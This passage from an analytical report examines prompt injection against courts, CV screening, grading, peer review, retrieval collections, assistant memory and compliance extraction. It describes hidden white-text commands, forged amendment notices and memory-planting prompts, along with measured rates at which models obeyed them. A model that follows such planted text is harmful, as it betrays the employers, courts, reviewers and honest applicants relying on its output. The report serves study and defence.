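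Accounts differ on the size of the hidden text and on who noticed it. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, published by 404 Media, says that the type was 3 points high and that someone working for the court spotted it. Jones Walker's lawyers say 4 points and credit Judge Walter Spader, as do Bush and Gray. In his order, Spader says only that "the Court" identified the text, which could mean him or someone working for the court. The accounts agree that a person became suspicious because the pages had more white space than Elliott's other filings; white letters still take up room on a printed page. 404 Media later downloaded the filings and found the text too.

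Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, and Spader denied the motion after reading a printed copy, according to a summary of the decision on Mondaq.

Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing* recounts that on 31 July Spader ordered Elliott to appear on 4 August and explain himself. The order warned him specifically about concealing text. He hid text again before the hearing, and once more on the morning of the hearing. Spader called this persistence "stunning". The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the later passages were nonsense rather than instructions to a model. They included a greeting and a link to a cartoon clip.

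On 6 August Spader withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott had to bring his filings to the clerk's office on paper. Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably work, and noted that Elliott could still pursue his case. None of the lawyers who wrote about the decision mentions an appeal. Bush and Gray describe it as apparently the first American sanction for prompt injection against a court. They doubt that the remedy would suit the US patent office, where examiners search applications with AI tools and filing on paper costs $400. They expect harsher consequences, including an unenforceable patent, to deter people there.

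### Why the attempt was enough

Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side contacts the judge without the other side knowing. Courts forbid this because the absent party cannot reply. New York Bariatric's lawyers could answer the motion's visible text, but not an instruction they could not see. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length, including Spader's remark that the message was hidden from the court as well. In that respect it is worse than an ordinary ex parte communication, because a judge who receives an improper letter knows about it and can disclose it or step aside, while a judge who reads a steered summary may have no idea that anything is wrong.

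The comparison to secretly addressing the court fits less well when the target is the other side's software. A command that weakens the employer's defence, as in Parauapebas, doesn't need to reach the judge, so it more closely resembles tampering with the opponent's files. Spader's broader argument covers both cases. He wrote that a filing is a communication to the court and the opposing party, and that its integrity depends on the text the reader sees matching what the filer wrote. He also warned lawyers that hidden commands could enter their own tools through an opponent's documents, a witness statement or an expert report.

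Elliott's hidden text had not reached any model at the court, so Spader also had to explain what he was punishing. "The wrong lies in the attempt," he wrote. He reasoned that Elliott had aimed the text at any tool a reader might use, and that a concealed falsehood is improper even if the person it was meant for never reads it. He took the concealment as evidence of purpose, because Elliott could have addressed the use of AI in visible text.

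A practical argument supports the same rule. If judges punished only successful attempts, they would have to prove what a model would have written without the hidden text, and filers would lose nothing when an attempt failed.

Connecticut had adopted a rule on AI in June, but it requires people to verify a model's output, and Elliott had interfered with the input. Spader therefore relied on older duties of candour and good faith and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He distinguished the case from one in which Connecticut's Supreme Court had sanctioned a lawyer over citations invented by AI, because that lawyer had been negligent, while Elliott had acted deliberately. As an illustration, he cited the Brazilian judgment from Parauapebas, which he had translated with Google's Gemini. That judgment quotes the hidden command, so Gemini presumably received the command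 as part of the text to translate.

Neither Spader nor the Brazilian critics of Parauapebas object to litigants using AI. Ramos Neto and his co-authors consider it ordinary work to give instructions to one's own model, but wrong to hide instructions for someone else's model to defeat its owner's purpose.

### The claim to be auditing the court

Elliott told Spader he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen. Some of his motions had come back with only the word "denied", and he wanted to know whether anyone had read them. He said he had copied part of the text into another filing by mistake and that the later messages were a joke, but Spader did not believe him.

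Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* quotes an email to 404 Media in which Elliott argued that either the court had no AI system and nobody would ever have discovered the instruction, or it had one and the instruction would have confirmed this, so the audit would have served its purpose.

He left out that a person found the text. The audit was also badly designed. To learn whether a model was reading his filings, he needed an instruction that would leave a recognisable trace in the output and gain him nothing. Instead, he asked for agreement and a particular ruling. If he had won the motion, he could not have known whether he had steered a model or persuaded a judge, and he would have benefited either way.

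His complaint is easier to sympathise with than his method, since litigants often cannot find out whether a person or a model read what they filed. The lawyer in Zanin's case also said that he had resorted to hidden text because courts had ignored his point. Spader suspected that AI might have contributed to the grievance too. He observed that someone who asks a chatbot only for support will get it, and may then blame a lost motion on bias instead of a weak argument.

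### Why the known cases are nearly all failures

These cases are weak evidence that hidden commands don't work on courts, because of how each one came to light.

| Case | What revealed the text | What is known about the effect on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas | Alert from Galileu | Galileu blocked the text |
| São Paulo state court | Judges using AI tools under supervision | No effect reported |
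| Salvador, Bahia | Galileu | No effect reported |
| 11 cases that the STJ had already decided | Outside lawyers | Unknown |
| STF, Zanin | The court's technology office | Zanin says he does not use AI |
| STF, Moraes | Maria Shield | No effect reported |
| Elliott | A person who noticed white space | The court had no model reading filings |

The court in Parauapebas learned of the attempt because its software stopped it. In Connecticut there was no model to steer. An attempt would be most likely to succeed in a court that uses a model, does not screen what the model reads and trusts its summary, and such a court is also the least likely to find the hidden text.

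The size of this bias depends on how much harder successes are to find than failures. Let s be the share of attempts that steer a model's output, f the chance that someone discovers a failed attempt, and g the chance that someone discovers a successful one. The share of successes among the discovered cases is then sg / (sg + (1 − s)f). Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of 1,000 attempts work, and that people discover half of the failures but only 2 percent of the successes. They would find 400 failures and 4 successes, so successes would make up about 1 percent of the known cases, compared with 20 percent of all attempts. Ten cases drawn at random from the known ones would include no successes about 90 percent of the time.

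The court record does not establish the real values, but there is other evidence that legal tools can follow hidden text. Jones Walker's lawyers describe a demonstration in which researchers used a document to make an assistant from the legal publisher vLex display a fake login page. That was a different product doing a different task, so the result can't be used to estimate how often a petition would steer a court's system.

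Searching filings for hidden text can give a better count because the text stays in the file whether or not it worked, though the search must recognise how the text was hidden. The STJ's scan of almost six million filings was a search of this kind. According to the STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia* (2026), the court's technology committee heard in August that machines bought for AI were already being used to analyse prompt injection. Searching for hidden text cannot show what a command did. To find that out, a court would have to recover the model's input, rerun the model with and without the hidden passage, and check whether the judge relied on any difference in the output.

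More searching could also explain the run of cases since May, so those cases are weak evidence on whether attempts are becoming more common. *Sneaky Blinders* predicted that few lawyers would repeat the Parauapebas conduct, since professional rules and heavy sanctions should deter them. The later cases are evidence against that prediction, though some of the petitions may predate the ruling. Brazil may stand out partly because its courts use software such as Galileu and Maria Shield, which finds hidden text that other courts would miss.

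Ramos Neto and his co-authors consider undetected injection the more serious problem. They argue that if a hidden command takes effect, it proves that the court adopted the model's output without the human supervision that Brazilian rules require. That goes too far, because even a judge who checks a summary carefully can miss an omission. But they are right that courts have focused on the filers. Judges can punish the attempt itself, so they have had little need to find out whether any of these commands worked.

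## Manipulated rankings of applicants, bids and papers

Researchers know more about whether planted text changes a ranking than about whether it changes a court ruling, because they can run the same CV or paper through a model with and without the text. Their results range from almost no effect to a near-certain jump to the top of the list, depending on the model, the wording and the task. The people harmed by a manipulated ranking are also less able to detect it. The employer in Parauapebas could open the petition and look for the hidden line, but a rejected job applicant never sees the other applicants' files, so she is unlikely to learn that one of them used planted text to take her place.

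### Scoring, comparing and listing

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use a model as a judge: scoring one item against set criteria, choosing the better of two items, or ranking a longer list. The paper represents each judgment as R = P(X, C), where X is the set of items, C is the context (instructions, criteria and any worked examples), P is the model's evaluation and R is the result. An applicant normally writes one item in X, while whoever writes C sets the standard for all the items.

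When an employer uses a language model to score 1,000 CVs one at a time, each CV goes in a separate prompt. Text planted in one CV can raise that applicant's score but can't change anyone else's, so the other applicants lose only when the employer sorts the scores and sets a cutoff. On a ten-point scale, many applicants will be tied, and one extra point may move an applicant ahead of a hundred others.

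When a model compares two submissions, both appear in the same prompt, so text planted in one can praise it or disparage the other. The order of the two submissions can also affect the outcome, an effect that Al Masoud and colleagues call position bias. Comparing every pair among 1,000 applicants would take 499,500 prompts, so an office is more likely to compare only finalists, and a single manipulated win may then decide who gets the job.

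When the model ranks a whole list at once, all the applicants' texts are in the same prompt, so a successful instruction in one of them can reorder the entire list. If one applicant rises four places, the others fall by a total of four. But if only a fixed number of applicants can be selected, an applicant who is moved above the cutoff displaces whoever was just inside it.

### A shortlist of 50

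Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 interview places. Ten applicants hide instructions in their CVs, and none of the ten would otherwise be shortlisted. If the attack gets 30 percent of them shortlisted, they take three places, or 6 percent of the total, and the applicants who would have ranked 48th, 49th and 50th lose their interviews.

With m attackers, success rate p and K places, the expected share of wrongly filled places is mp/K.

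| Success rate | Places wrongly filled, on average | Share of the shortlist | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 10% | 1 | 2% | 65% |
| 30% | 3 | 6% | 97% |
| 60% | 6 | 12% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | 18% | Practically certain |

The last column assumes that the ten attempts succeed or fail independently. If all ten applicants copied the same line from the same website, their attempts would probably succeed or fail together. The average number of wrong places would stay the same, but the employer would see either none or close to ten.

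The result also depends on how selective the competition is. If the shortlist had only ten places, three wrongly filled places would be 30 percent of it, although a higher bar would presumably make each attack less likely to succeed. The calculation also assumes that the ten attackers are unqualified, because an applicant who hides an instruction but would have made the shortlist anyway displaces nobody.

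### What planted text does to a list of ten

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of planted text on rankings by having GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank lists of ten synthetic CVs for an IT support job with and without it. Some of the text only praised the candidate and added no qualification. The rest was a command to rank the candidate above everyone else whatever the CV contained.

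In one set of lists, all ten candidates had five years' experience. In the other, five candidates had ten years and five had five years. The table gives the average number of places a candidate gained when only that candidate had planted text.

| Model | Planted text | Equal candidates | Stronger candidate in a mixed list | Weaker candidate in a mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
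| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Command | 4.1 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Command | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that planted text can "occasionally" let a weaker candidate overtake a stronger one, but their figures suggest a much worse problem when the planted text is a command and the model is DeepSeek. Even if the model had originally put all five weaker candidates in the bottom five places, their average place would have been eighth. A gain of 6.5 places takes that average to 1.5, ahead of nearly all the stronger candidates. If an employer had used DeepSeek this way, any applicant could have reached the top of the ranking by adding one sentence.

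The gains shrank as more candidates planted text. In the tests with DeepSeek and equal candidates, they fell close to zero once about 80 percent of the CVs contained planted text. But candidates who plant nothing can still lose several places when the average gain is small. If eight of ten equal candidates plant text and a model ranks all eight above the other two, the eight gain an average of one place each, while the other two lose an average of four. Baxi and colleagues did not measure the effect on candidates who left their CVs alone, and they did not model shortlists or human review.

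They also tested only one job, two short pieces of text and one measure of quality (years of experience). A real CV gives a model more information, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

### Hidden text in 196,682 CVs

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) searched real applicants' CVs for hidden text. The recruitment software company hireEZ supplied 196,682 CVs with names and contact details removed. Its applicant-matching product was the source of 83,277, from July 2024 to November 2025, and employers' applicant-tracking systems were the source of the other 113,405, from July 2019 to December 2025.

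The detector first used fixed rules to find text that a reader would probably miss, for example because it was smaller than 4 points or nearly the same colour as the page. A language model then judged whether each passage was an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident, such as a leftover from a template. The detector flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1 percent.

Over 90 percent of the flagged CVs held only hidden professional content, such as lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. CVs with hidden commands to a model made up 9.5 percent of the flagged CVs in the newer collection and 4.3 percent in the older one, or roughly 140 CVs altogether, 0.07 percent of the total. A pool of 1,000 applicants would therefore contain about ten CVs with hidden text but, on average, fewer than one with a hidden command. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication,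 wrote in a heading that 1 percent of résumés carry hidden instructions, though its article explains that most of those résumés don't.

In recruitment, too, hidden keywords predate language models. Between 2019 and 2023, the detector flagged 0.6 to 0.8 percent of the CVs from tracking systems, when applicants were presumably aiming at ordinary keyword searches. The rate rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024 but returned to its old range in the second half of 2025, at 0.67 percent, although the paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. The estimated number of affected CVs in the matching product kept growing because the number of applications grew.

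Zhang and colleagues call 1 percent a conservative lower bound, since their detector must have missed some cases. From a manual check, they estimated that 86.1 percent of its flags were correct and the rest were false positives. They found no hidden text in 100 CVs that neither this detector nor a second one had flagged. But with a sample of 100, the true rate among such CVs could still be as high as about 3 percent, which would mean more missed cases than detected ones. About 1 percent is a reasonable estimate for this company's data, though the true rate could be higher or lower. One author works for hireEZ, which has built both detectors into its product.

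The study by Zhang and colleagues is good evidence that applicants try these attacks, but it doesn't show whether they work, because the CVs carried no record of who was hired or shortlisted and the team deliberately did not test the attacks on working systems. Baxi and colleagues did test effects, but they used praise and commands, while applicants mostly hide keywords. Neither team measured how much a hidden list of skills helps a candidate with a current model.

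Individual employers find such text too. Search Engine Journal reported that Ya'el Courtney, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, found white 2.25-point text in several CVs while screening applications for a laboratory technician in July 2026. The text contained instructions for an AI system to advance the candidate. In some of the CVs, it also instructed the system not to disclose this, which makes an innocent explanation hard to believe.

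### Models as graders

In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 trials in which language models graded papers, some containing text that a submission's author might plant. They used 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. Each model scored every paper from 0 to 2 on five criteria, including structure and use of evidence, for a total out of 10. The researchers compared a version of each paper without planted text to six versions with a short or long command to award full marks at the beginning, middle or end. They repeated each combination ten times.

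Planted text raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10, across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5's scores barely changed. Of the stronger models, only Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose by more than 10 percentage points, which happened when a long command was placed at the beginning or middle of a research paper. Planted text raised scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by nearly 20 percentage points.

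Wanjura and colleagues consider 2.6 points negligible for most grading, which seems right for a teacher marking an essay. The difference matters more in a competition with many applicants near the cut-off. If the scores of 1,000 applicants follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, an extra 2.6 points lifts someone from about 71st place to 50th. The 2.6 points are also an average across models that hardly reacted and one that sometimes reacted strongly, so an institution needs the figure for its own model.

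The models that resisted the commands mentioned them in only 1.4 percent of trials, so a teacher cannot tell from a sensible-looking grade whether the paper contained a command.

Whether hidden text affects a model also depends on how the software passes the submission to it. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave six models PDFs containing sums such as 1 + 2 and planted text that named an answer. GPT-4o, for instance, marked a correct sum as false when instructed to in white text. When the researchers showed the models screenshots of two of the files, none of the models could see the white text. The check covered only two files, but the result is what one would expect if white text reaches the model only through text extraction.

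In all these experiments, the attacker controlled the submission. Attacking the grader's own instructions, C in Al Masoud's formula, is much easier. A model is supposed to follow its grading criteria, so training it to resist planted commands offers no protection against an insider or supplier who can edit those criteria. A new criterion that only one bidder meets would change every bidder's score and leave nothing suspicious in any bid. It might also pass for a policy choice. The scores from Wanjura's trials cannot be used to estimate the size of this effect.

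### Peer review

Journals and conferences usually have other researchers review a paper before accepting it. These reviewers are often unpaid and short of time, and some give the paper to a chatbot. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) cites estimates that models wrote or helped write between 15 and 21 percent of reviews at major AI conferences.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions to language models in papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before review. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Search Engine Journal. Zhicheng Lin counted 18 such manuscripts in the commentary *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. Some told a model to write a positive review. Others contained detailed evaluation schemes that looked like real criteria but favoured the paper. Lin's count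 documents attempts and does not show that any of the papers got a better review because of them.

Torrielli, Locci and two colleagues at the University of Turin then tested how well this works in a 2026 preprint, *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*. They added invisible instructions to 100 papers from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and uploaded the files to ChatGPT and Gemini through the ordinary web pages, as a reviewer would. All the papers were from before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They report that ChatGPT followed the instructions in 78 percent of 5,600 trials and Gemini in 86 percent. Instructions to write a positive review worked 93 percent of the time on ChatGPT and 86 percent on Gemini. Instructions near the beginning of a paper worked better than those near the end.

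The journal *Scientometrics* published a larger version of the study in July 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that it covers 42,000 outputs and that instructions to write a positive review succeeded more than 98 percent of the time on both systems. The article describes 100 papers, two systems, five kinds of instruction, three positions and five runs of each, which makes only 15,000 outputs, so the experiment must have varied something else.

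These rates are hard to reconcile with the small effects that Wanjura and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and different wording. Torrielli designed his instructions to blend into the document or imitate system settings, while Wanjura and colleagues used simple commands. Wanjura and colleagues also compared each score to a no-attack baseline. Torrielli's main rates measure how often the model's output matched the hidden instructions, so they may well include praise that a chatbot would have given a good paper anyway.

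Torrielli also compared the tone of steered and human reviews, using a standard program that rates text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Steered ChatGPT reviews averaged 0.967, while human reviews averaged 0.827 for accepted papers and 0.816 for rejected ones. Because the human scores barely differ between accepted and rejected papers, they cannot be used to judge how much a warmer tone would help an author. The preprint reports that the attack can also steer acceptance recommendations, which is closer to what an author wants. However, a steered review would matter only if the conference counted it, and most papers have more than one reviewer.

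The experiments make it likely that a carefully worded instruction can steer a careless reviewer who uses a chatbot, and that a strong model with a fixed scoring scheme is harder to steer. Neither team tested both arrangements on the same model, so the scoring scheme may not be the reason for the difference.

### Were the hidden prompts traps?

One author of the 2025 manuscripts planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a test of whether reviewers were breaking the rules by using models. Some reviewers were indeed breaking the rules, but Lin rejected the defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A test could have told the model not to review the paper.

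Lin has the better argument. A successful test would have rewarded the person who ran it, as with Matthew Elliott's supposed audit of the Connecticut court, and an author who received a glowing review would have had no reason to report the reviewer. The defence would be more believable from an author who had told the conference about the test beforehand.

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has since set a real trap by hiding instructions in its 2026 submissions that would make a model copy randomly chosen phrases into its review. The phrases did not favour any author, and an honest reviewer would be very unlikely to use them by chance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions. The papers belonged to 398 reviewers who had broken rules on model use that they had explicitly accepted.

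NeurIPS also planted prompts in 2026, and some researchers objected to being treated as suspects, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). One reviewer, Auer, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which makes some hidden text visible. He told The Transmitter that he initially rejected the first paper he was reviewing because of the prompts he found. Prompts planted to catch reviewers who use AI can thus hurt authors who did nothing wrong, unless the organisers tell reviewers what to do when they find them.

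Torrielli argues that traps and attacks succeed or fail together, because both depend on a model following text in the document. That is mostly right for the chatbots he tested, but it could change, because a developer could train a model to ignore instructions to inflate a rating but still copy a harmless phrase. A conference that relies on such a trap should test it on each new model, because if a model ignores the trap, its review won't contain the phrase that would reveal its use.

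### Bids, grants, admissions and benefits

None of these studies used bids, grant applications, university admissions files or benefit claims. The risk for those is inferred from hiring, grading and peer review, and the inference is stronger for some than for others.

Grant proposals are closest to the research papers in the experiments, and experts often review them similarly. University admissions resemble the shortlist of 50 because many applicants compete for few places and those near the cutoff differ little. The result for GPT-4o mini is especially relevant to admissions offices that score essays with a small, cheap model.

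Public contracts have few bidders and usually one winner, so a single manipulated comparison can decide who wins. Suppliers also have more money at stake than most job applicants and can afford to test their wording. But agencies normally score price separately, and planted text cannot make a bid cheaper. Some companies already try to influence models in their favour. Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft found 31 companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to insert themselves into the memory of AI assistants, though it does not link any of them to a public tender.

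Benefits are different because eligibility usually depends on a fixed standard. If the disability applicant from the earlier example steers the model into recommending approval, the agency may pay money it does not owe, but no other claimant loses a place. But when the agency ranks claims, for instance to decide which ones to check for fraud, planted text that lowers one claim's rank moves an honest claimant closer to the top of the list.

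## Corrupted records and poisoned reference material

A manipulated ranking affects one round of decisions, but a manipulated summary can affect many more because an official saves it in a file that other officials and models will consult for years. An attacker can also plant material in a collection that a model searches, such as a policy manual, and so influence every case that depends on it.

### How an omission becomes a finding

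Suppose the disability applicant from the earlier example has a part-time job, and her bank statements show wages of $900 a month. She hides a line in the PDF telling the model to leave out the payments from her employer.

1. In March the model summarises her application. The summary covers her diagnosis and her rent but not her wages. Every sentence in it is true.
2. An official skims the summary, sees nothing wrong and saves it as a case note under his own name. The hidden line stays behind in the PDF, so a search of the case notes for hidden text would find nothing.
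3. In November a second official reviews the claim and asks the office assistant whether the claimant has any earnings. The retrieval software picks the case note, which is short and uses the agency's vocabulary, over a scanned bank statement that consists mostly of numbers. The model answers that the file shows no earnings.
4. The second official writes "no earnings" in the review. The March note merely failed to mention wages, but the November review denies that there are any.
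5. The agency sends the review to the state housing office, which uses it to calculate a rent subsidy. The housing office never receives the bank statements.

The applicant's influence becomes hard to trace at step 2, when the official's name replaces hers as the author. By step 4, two notes seem to confirm each other. Suppose a reader initially thinks the applicant is equally likely to have earnings or not, and that a note showing no earnings is nine times as likely if she has none. One such note should make the reader 90 percent confident that she has none. Two independent notes would justify almost 99 percent confidence. But the second official relied on the first note, so the reader should stay at 90 percent.

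There are no known confirmed cases of this kind in public agencies. The closest are the 40 STJ filings with hidden commands, but no report describes anyone saving a steered summary. As with court filings, this is only weakly reassuring, because nothing in the March note would prompt anyone to look for a problem. The evidence on how steered text persists comes from experiments, most of which test reference collections instead of case files.

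### The two conditions for poisoning a collection

Poisoning means planting false information or instructions in a source that a model will consult later. Retrieval software typically converts each passage in a collection into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. To work, a planted passage must rank high enough to enter the prompt when someone asks the target question, and must then change the answer even though the prompt usually contains accurate passages too.

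If R means that the software retrieves the planted passage and A means that the model gives the attacker's answer, the attack success rate is

P(R and A) = P(R) × P(A | R),

where P(A | R) is the chance that the model adopts the planted passage once it is in the prompt.

The experiment with the reference collection most like a public agency's is in a master's thesis by He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. The collection was the UK government's guidance on building regulations, divided into 850 passages. The experiment used 150 questions, most of them about exact values such as the minimum width of an escape stair. For each question, the attack added one, three or five passages that stated a wrong value in the style of the regulations.

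A single planted passage reached the prompt every time, so P(R) was 1. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value and omitted the correct one. With one planted passage, this happened in only 16.0 percent of answers for one half of the questions and 10.7 percent for the other. With five, the rates rose to 21.8 and 26.7 percent. It never happened in 450 answers from the clean collection. These rates understate the damage, because with five planted passages about 60 percent of the answers lacked the correct value, whether or not the attacker's value had replaced it.

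In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) planted one document per question in much larger collections and found almost the reverse, with documents that were harder to get retrieved but much more persuasive. In a collection of 361,000 Wikipedia passages, the software retrieved the planted document for 84.6 percent of questions, and the model endorsed the attacker's answer for 57.5 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a P(A | R) of about 68 percent. The main results assume that the attacker can inspect the retrieval model, which an outsider usually can't. The average retrieval rate was 64.7 percent against retrieval models the attacker had not seen.

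Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, gave the attacker only a chat window, six preliminary questions and one planted document. They counted an attack as successful only if the software retrieved the document and the model endorsed the document's answer.

| Experiment | Passages in the collection | Planted per question | Retrieved | Attacker's answer given | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
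| He | 850 | 1 | 100% | 11–16% | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| He | 850 | 5 | Over 99% | 22–27% | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| Qian | 361,000 | 1 | 84.6% | 57.5% | Llama 2 7B |
| Qian | 8.8 million | 1 | 81.3% | 54.8% | Llama 2 7B |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.7 million | 1 | Included in success rate | 82% | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5.2 million | 1 | Included in success rate | 82% | Llama 3.1 8B |
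| Zhao and colleagues | 8.8 million | 1 | Included in success rate | 40% | Llama 3.1 8B |

The two Llama models are small and old, which probably explains part of the gap between the thesis and the other experiments. The definitions also differ. An answer that gave both the right and the wrong value would fail the thesis's test but might pass a test of whether the model endorsed the attacker's answer.

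A large collection offers limited protection against planted passages. Qian's second collection was 24 times the size of the first, yet both rates fell by only about three percentage points. In a sampled test built from 21 million passages, the retrieval rate was still 74.2 percent. This is probably because a planted passage competes only with passages on the same subject, so adding passages on other subjects doesn't lower its rank. However, the thesis cites a reproduction by Lin in which the attack succeeded less often as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand.

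A small collection of general rules is especially exposed, because one rule can be relevant to nearly every question. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), one planted rule made up 1.6 percent of a policy collection, which implies about 60 rules in all. A benefits agency's manual for a single programme could easily be this small. The system retrieved the planted rule for about 85 percent of prompts, though a model may retrieve a rule without obeying it.

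### How many planted passages an attacker needs

A single planted passage is often enough to make a model give the attacker's answer. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), five planted passages produced the attacker's answer on 90 of 100 questions. When the researchers left in only one of the five at a time, it usually had the same effect. In *InceptionRAG* (2026), two planted documents among ten retrieved steered GPT-3.5 and Grok 4 Fast in 80 to 87.6 percent of cases, so a majority of accurate passages does not reliably protect the answer.

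Attack success varies a great deal between models. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested poisoned passages of at most 100 words on eight models from four vendors, and no attack was the strongest on all eight. Each of the five defences tested reduced attack success, but none stopped every attack. The paper's measure counts any answer that contains the value the attacker planted, even if the answer mentions it only to reject it, so it may overstate the harm.

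The lowest rates come from *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), where 3 of 50 attempts (6 percent) succeeded in a collection drawn from Wikipedia. The attacker there also had to keep the planted text out of answers to unrelated questions. Attackers who want a passage to last have good reason to do this, because an official who sees an odd passage in an unrelated answer may report it. The high rates in the other experiments may therefore overstate the risk to an agency whose staff read the retrieved passages.

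However, even a low success rate can do a lot of damage in a shared collection. A planted CV works once, for one applicant, but a planted passage can corrupt the answer each time someone asks the relevant question. If staff ask about the same rule 1,000 times a year and the attack works 11 percent of the time, about 110 answers will be wrong.

### False corrections

The experiments suggest that a planted passage is particularly likely to mislead a model when it claims to correct the record. Zhao and colleagues planted documents that said the standard answer had once been right, then reported an invented correction. One, for instance, gave 23 as the number of episodes in a season of a television drama, then cited a production record as confirming 24. These documents, which contained no commands, succeeded 82 percent of the time in two of the three collections, compared with 34 and 33 percent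 for documents that simply asserted the wrong answer.

The building-regulations thesis included three fake amendment notices dated 2026. The model answered the relevant questions 18 times and presented the invented value as current every time. Automatic scoring marked 10 of the 18 answers as correct because they mentioned the true value as the older rule. One fake notice lowered the required height of guarding at the edge of a roof from 1,100 to 1,000 millimetres, so a builder who followed the model's answer would put up a guard that is too low. Three notices are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

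An agency cannot solve the problem of forged corrections by telling the model to distrust all corrections, since real rules change through amendments and a model that preferred the older text would give outdated advice. The wording of a notice is not enough to establish whether it is real. One recommendation is that organisations add documents to the collection, including official amendments, only through an authenticated process.

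### Planted text that outlasts its source

LightRAG, the retrieval system in the thesis, uses a language model while building its index to write short descriptions of the things the documents mention, such as an escape stair, and of how they relate to each other. It stores these descriptions along with passages from the documents. When someone asks a question, it adds the relevant descriptions and passages to the prompt.

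In one test in the thesis, a filter blocked every passage from documents not on an approved list. No planted passage reached the prompt, and the attack success rate fell from 15.7 to 2.3 percent, but a few answers still gave the attacker's value. In a later run, the full prompt was recorded three times for each of two such questions. The planted claim appeared in the descriptions in all six prompts, but never in the passages. The descriptions did not record which document they came from, so the filter had no basis for removing them.

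A test with a genuine amendment confirmed the leak. The amendment was missing from the approved list, so the filter should have kept its contents out of the prompt. Yet the system correctly answered 17 of 20 questions that depended on the amendment, compared with 16 when it was on the list and 3 when it was not in the collection.

The same thing happens to the applicant's omission in the March case note. A model restates outside material, the system stores the restatement as its own, and a check on the original document no longer covers the restatement. Breitinger and colleagues mention but did not test the wider danger that an attacker could contaminate a store that investigators share and so affect later, unrelated cases.

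### Assistants that remember

Many office assistants save facts and preferences about a user and add them to later prompts. In a February report, Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts from the 31 companies mentioned in connection with public contracts, which work in fields including health, finance and legal services.

The companies put the prompts behind buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for the summary the reader wanted, but it also instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it treats it as the reader's own preference in later conversations. A procurement officer who clicked such a button and forgot about it may ask the assistant to compare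 suppliers weeks later and get a recommendation influenced by the saved instruction.

Real businesses made these attempts, including a security vendor. But Microsoft does not report that any of them changed a purchase or an official decision, and its account of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases earlier behaviour could no longer be reproduced. Microsoft sells one of the assistants, so it has an interest in reporting progress. The researchers also counted only links that appeared in emails, so the total leaves out any buttons that nobody emailed.

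A poisoned memory is easier to repair than a poisoned record because the user can open the assistant's settings, read what it has saved and delete the entry. But few people will check unless they suspect something, and deleting the entry does not change the reports and comparisons the assistant drafted while it was there. Security staff can search for suspicious links, but Microsoft's suggested searches go back at most 30 days, and a recorded click doesn't show whether the assistant saved anything.

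### Steered compliance documents

Companies have begun using language models to turn suppliers' paperwork into structured records, which other software then reads. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) used invented documents to test five models on six such tasks: product records, chemical hazard summaries, maintenance orders, suppliers' quotes, quality inspections and customs classification. They placed the attacker's text inside a source document or at the end of the prompt. The text was written to replace the task, suppress a fact, falsify a value, break the required format or leak data.

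Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 succeeded, or 65.1 percent. (The design described in the paper would produce 4,500 attempts, so the team must have left out some combinations.) Attacks using text inside a source document, which is all most outside attackers can control, succeeded 57.0 percent of the time.

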